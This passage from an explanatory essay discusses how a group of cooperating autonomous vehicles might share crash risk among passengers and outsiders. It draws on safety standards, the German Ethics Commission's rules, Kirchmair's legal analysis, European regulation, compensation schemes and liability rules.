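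Good statistics don't excuse a particular act either. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They suggest that, until people agree on a better rule for deliberate transfers of risk, a car that is about to harm somebody may try to reduce the harm but may not endanger anyone who was not already in danger. For example, it could not run over a pedestrian to avoid a tree, even to save several passengers.

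In a group, this would stop one vehicle from ordering another into a cyclist's path. It helps less with the ten vehicles, because the group chooses their places long before anyone expects a crash.

### Constraints instead of an average

Koopman and Widen turned this argument into new definitions in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. The table paraphrases them alongside those in ISO 26262 and UL 4600, a standard written specifically for autonomous vehicles.

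| Term | ISO 26262 | UL 4600 | Koopman and Widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or acceptable | Free of unreasonable risk | The vehicle's overall remaining risk is acceptable, as its safety case defines this | Meets all safety constraints, as a safety case shows |
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Probability and severity of a loss event | Probability of a loss or pattern of losses, and how much the consequences matter to stakeholders |
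| Harm or loss | Injury to people | Serious damage to people, animals, property or the environment | Any adverse outcome, including damage to the system itself and wider costs to society |
| What a safety case must show | The vehicle's systems achieve functional safety | The system is safe for a given use in a given environment | Engineers have ensured that the system meets a comprehensive set of constraints |

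A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders place on risk or on another aspect of the system. Safety engineering is the methodical process of ensuring that the system meets every constraint throughout its life. One constraint can be the absence of unreasonable risk, and another can be a lower total risk than that of human drivers. Others might limit the risk to any individual or rule out patterns such as harm falling mainly on pedestrians.

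Engineers might require that the ten vehicles' total risk stay below 20 and that nobody face more risk than when travelling alone. Fixed places meet the first constraint but break the second. Taking turns meets both if engineers average each person's risk over ten trips. If the second constraint applies to every trip, taking turns breaks it because somebody always faces a risk of 3.

A defender of ISO 26262 could reply that no new definition is needed. Under the standard, society's moral concepts determine which risks are unreasonable, and those concepts could include fairness. Koopman and Widen expect companies to choose whichever interpretation is cheapest to comply with, so they want the wider requirement in writing.

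If every constraint must hold, one badly chosen constraint could block an arrangement that would save lives. Koopman would set each threshold at "good enough" instead of perfect. The proposed limit on risk transfer is "no substantive increase of risk to an identifiable road user demographic". A randomly chosen person in the last vehicle is not a demographic, but if the last place always went to the oldest vehicle, people who could not afford a newer one would bear the extra risk, and the arrangement would probably exceed that limit.

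The planning method in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) treats fairness less strictly, by penalising large differences between people's risks. As with other weighted scores, a large enough improvement in another part of the score can outweigh the penalty.

### Should a group minimise total harm?

The case for minimising total harm is that more people die under every alternative. If the ten vehicles refuse to cooperate because one place is more dangerous, eight more people die in a million trips. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) argues that governments' duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights may favour protecting the larger group, even when the smaller group is almost certain to die. In surveys, most people also want a car to sacrifice one person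 to save five, though Kirchmair warns that surveys alone cannot settle the question.

Opponents object that no single person enjoys the total. Nine people are safer, but that does not make up for the tenth person's death.

The Ethics Commission mostly took this view. Its rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. The commission added, "It is also prohibited to offset victims against one another," but then wrote that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."

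The commission explained that such programming could be justified if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". Nobody would know beforehand who the victims would be, so the programming would have been in everyone's interest, including the victims'. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but reduces the overall risk of infection. But it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and rejected any duty to sacrifice oneself. Its members could not agree on what to do when several people are already in immediate danger.

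Fixed places would fail the equal-measure test because they halve the risk for nine people but raise it by half for the tenth. Taking turns seems to pass, since it lowers everyone's average risk by 40%. Drawing lots before each trip has the same effect, even for people who travel only once.

Kirchmair finds the commission's reasoning confused because it accepts programming that reduces the number of victims but forbids offsetting victims against one another. A member of the commission defended the distinction in TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. Germany's constitutional court had ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane to save more people on the ground, but the state can identify the plane's passengers, whereas a car's programmers do not know whom their rules will harm.

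Kirchmair draws a different conclusion from the same uncertainty, using the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own position. Road users who did not know which group they would be in could reasonably prefer a rule that protects the larger group. The argument is weaker when people know their position. For example, if a lorry always goes last because it has the best brakes, its driver has no reason to expect a safer place next time.

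It may also matter how a group puts somebody at risk. In a puzzle that Kirchmair discusses, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley away from five people towards one, or somebody can push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that diverting the trolley could be acceptable but pushing the man could not, because diverting acts on the threat and pushing acts on a person. Similarly, extra danger in the last vehicle is a side effect of the formation, whereas parking an occupied car across a road to stop a runaway lorry would use its passengers as a barrier. Kirchmair cautions that philosophers designed the puzzle to explain moral intuitions, and that it gives no direct guidance on how to program a car.

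### What later European rules require

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues advised the European Commission to treat such dilemmas as an extreme case of everyday risk management. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of harm, for example, cars could give them more space, as long as the total harm to any other category of road user does not rise above its present level. This limit applies to each category as a whole, so it might still allow one driver's risk to rise if drivers overall were no worse off.

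They would also consider letting a car break a traffic rule for safety, such as by mounting a kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass, but never for comfort or efficiency, so a lorry could not ignore a legal following distance to save fuel.

Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act requires an accident-avoidance system that reduces harm, gives human life the highest priority and ignores personal characteristics. Parliament left out the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another, and according to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, the law does not explicitly prohibit comparing the number of victims. Kirchmair writes that a 2022 decree added that a car may not give other road users or bystanders less protection than its own occupants. The decree followed a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's cars would put their occupants first. EU Regulation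 2022/1426 contains a rule similar to the decree's.

These provisions cover how one vehicle treats the people inside and outside it, but not how a group of vehicles may divide risk among their passengers.

### Consent, compensation and taking turns

People may choose to accept danger for others, as lifeboat crews do. To consent to the last place in the group, a passenger would have to know about the higher risk and be able to refuse it. An owner who accepts a software licence has not consented on behalf of a passenger, let alone a cyclist.

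Payment could make the exchange fairer. Suppose people value each 1-in-a-million reduction in their risk of death at £2. Compared with travelling alone, nine people gain £2 worth of safety and the tenth loses £2 worth. If the nine each paid the tenth 40p, the tenth would receive £3.60, and everyone would be £1.60 better off. In a taxi, however, the owner might receive the payment while the passenger took the risk.

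Taking turns requires no prices, but members have to stay in the group long enough to get their safer trips. Changing places also adds danger. If it added more than 0.8 in a million to each person's risk per trip, everyone would be safer travelling alone. *Fair and Safe* (2025) describes a way to share priority fairly over time among vehicles at an intersection, where the burden is mainly delay, which is easier to make up for later than an injury. Grid operators could likewise rotate the districts they disconnect during load shedding.

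Having the vehicles swap places does not help people outside the group. If the group raised a cyclist's risk from 0.5 to 1 in a million, the cyclist's risk would stay at 1 in a million after a swap, because the cyclist never gets one of the safer places.

An owner might also have good reasons to refuse to join. A car with unusually good safety equipment might have a risk of 1 in a million when travelling alone, so joining a group with an average risk of 1.2 in a million would make its passengers less safe. Other owners might doubt that the cars would take turns. If the safest cars stayed out, the group could become more dangerous for the rest, and more of them might leave.

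A government could make joining compulsory, but the Ethics Commission considered a legal duty to use fully automated transport ethically questionable if it reduces a person to a "mere network element" (rule 6). The commission added that a general improvement in safety could not by itself justify compulsion. A narrower law might require vehicles to cooperate only in emergencies, such as when an ambulance needs to pass, and leave platooning voluntary.

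### Who is liable when an instruction harms a member?

Suppose a group's software instructs the last vehicle to reduce the gap ahead of it to 10 metres. The vehicle ahead then brakes without sending a warning, and the crash injures a passenger in the last vehicle. The passenger might sue the company whose software issued the instruction, the maker that designed the last vehicle to obey it, or the owner or maker of the vehicle that failed to send a warning.

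The Ethics Commission expected responsibility to shift from drivers to manufacturers, operators, and the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. In Germany, a person called a technical supervisor oversees a driverless vehicle. CMS explains that the supervisor is not liable as a driver but may be liable under general tort law. If an attacker sent the instruction, the manufacturer could be liable for neglecting its cybersecurity duties under section 1f of the Road Traffic Act. The vehicle's registered keeper is generally not liable for unauthorised use unless the keeper's negligence made it possible.

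Koopman and Widen say US law has not settled who is responsible when a computer drives negligently. They would hold the computer to the same standard as a human driver and make the manufacturer responsible. Injured people could still bring product liability claims, but ordinary negligence claims would be cheaper for routine crashes. Breaking a traffic law without an excuse automatically counts as negligence, so an instruction from the group might not protect a company whose car ran a red light.

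Group accidents often have several causes, and US states divide fault in different ways. Suppose an owner lets a vehicle with worn tyres join a group, is hurt in a crash, and suffers losses of $500,000. The table shows what the owner could recover if a court found the owner 20% or 60% at fault.

| Rule | Owner 20% at fault | Owner 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $400,000 | $200,000 |
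| Modified comparative fault | $400,000 | Nothing |
| Contributory negligence | Nothing | Nothing |

A passenger who knew nothing about the tyres would normally not be at fault, but might struggle to prove which message or machine caused the crash. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that new insurance schemes could compensate victims without first deciding who was to blame. A group could fund such a scheme from its members' fees and cover outsiders as well. The group would still need to record who sent each instruction and which vehicle followed it, so that the insurer could recover the money from whoever was at fault.
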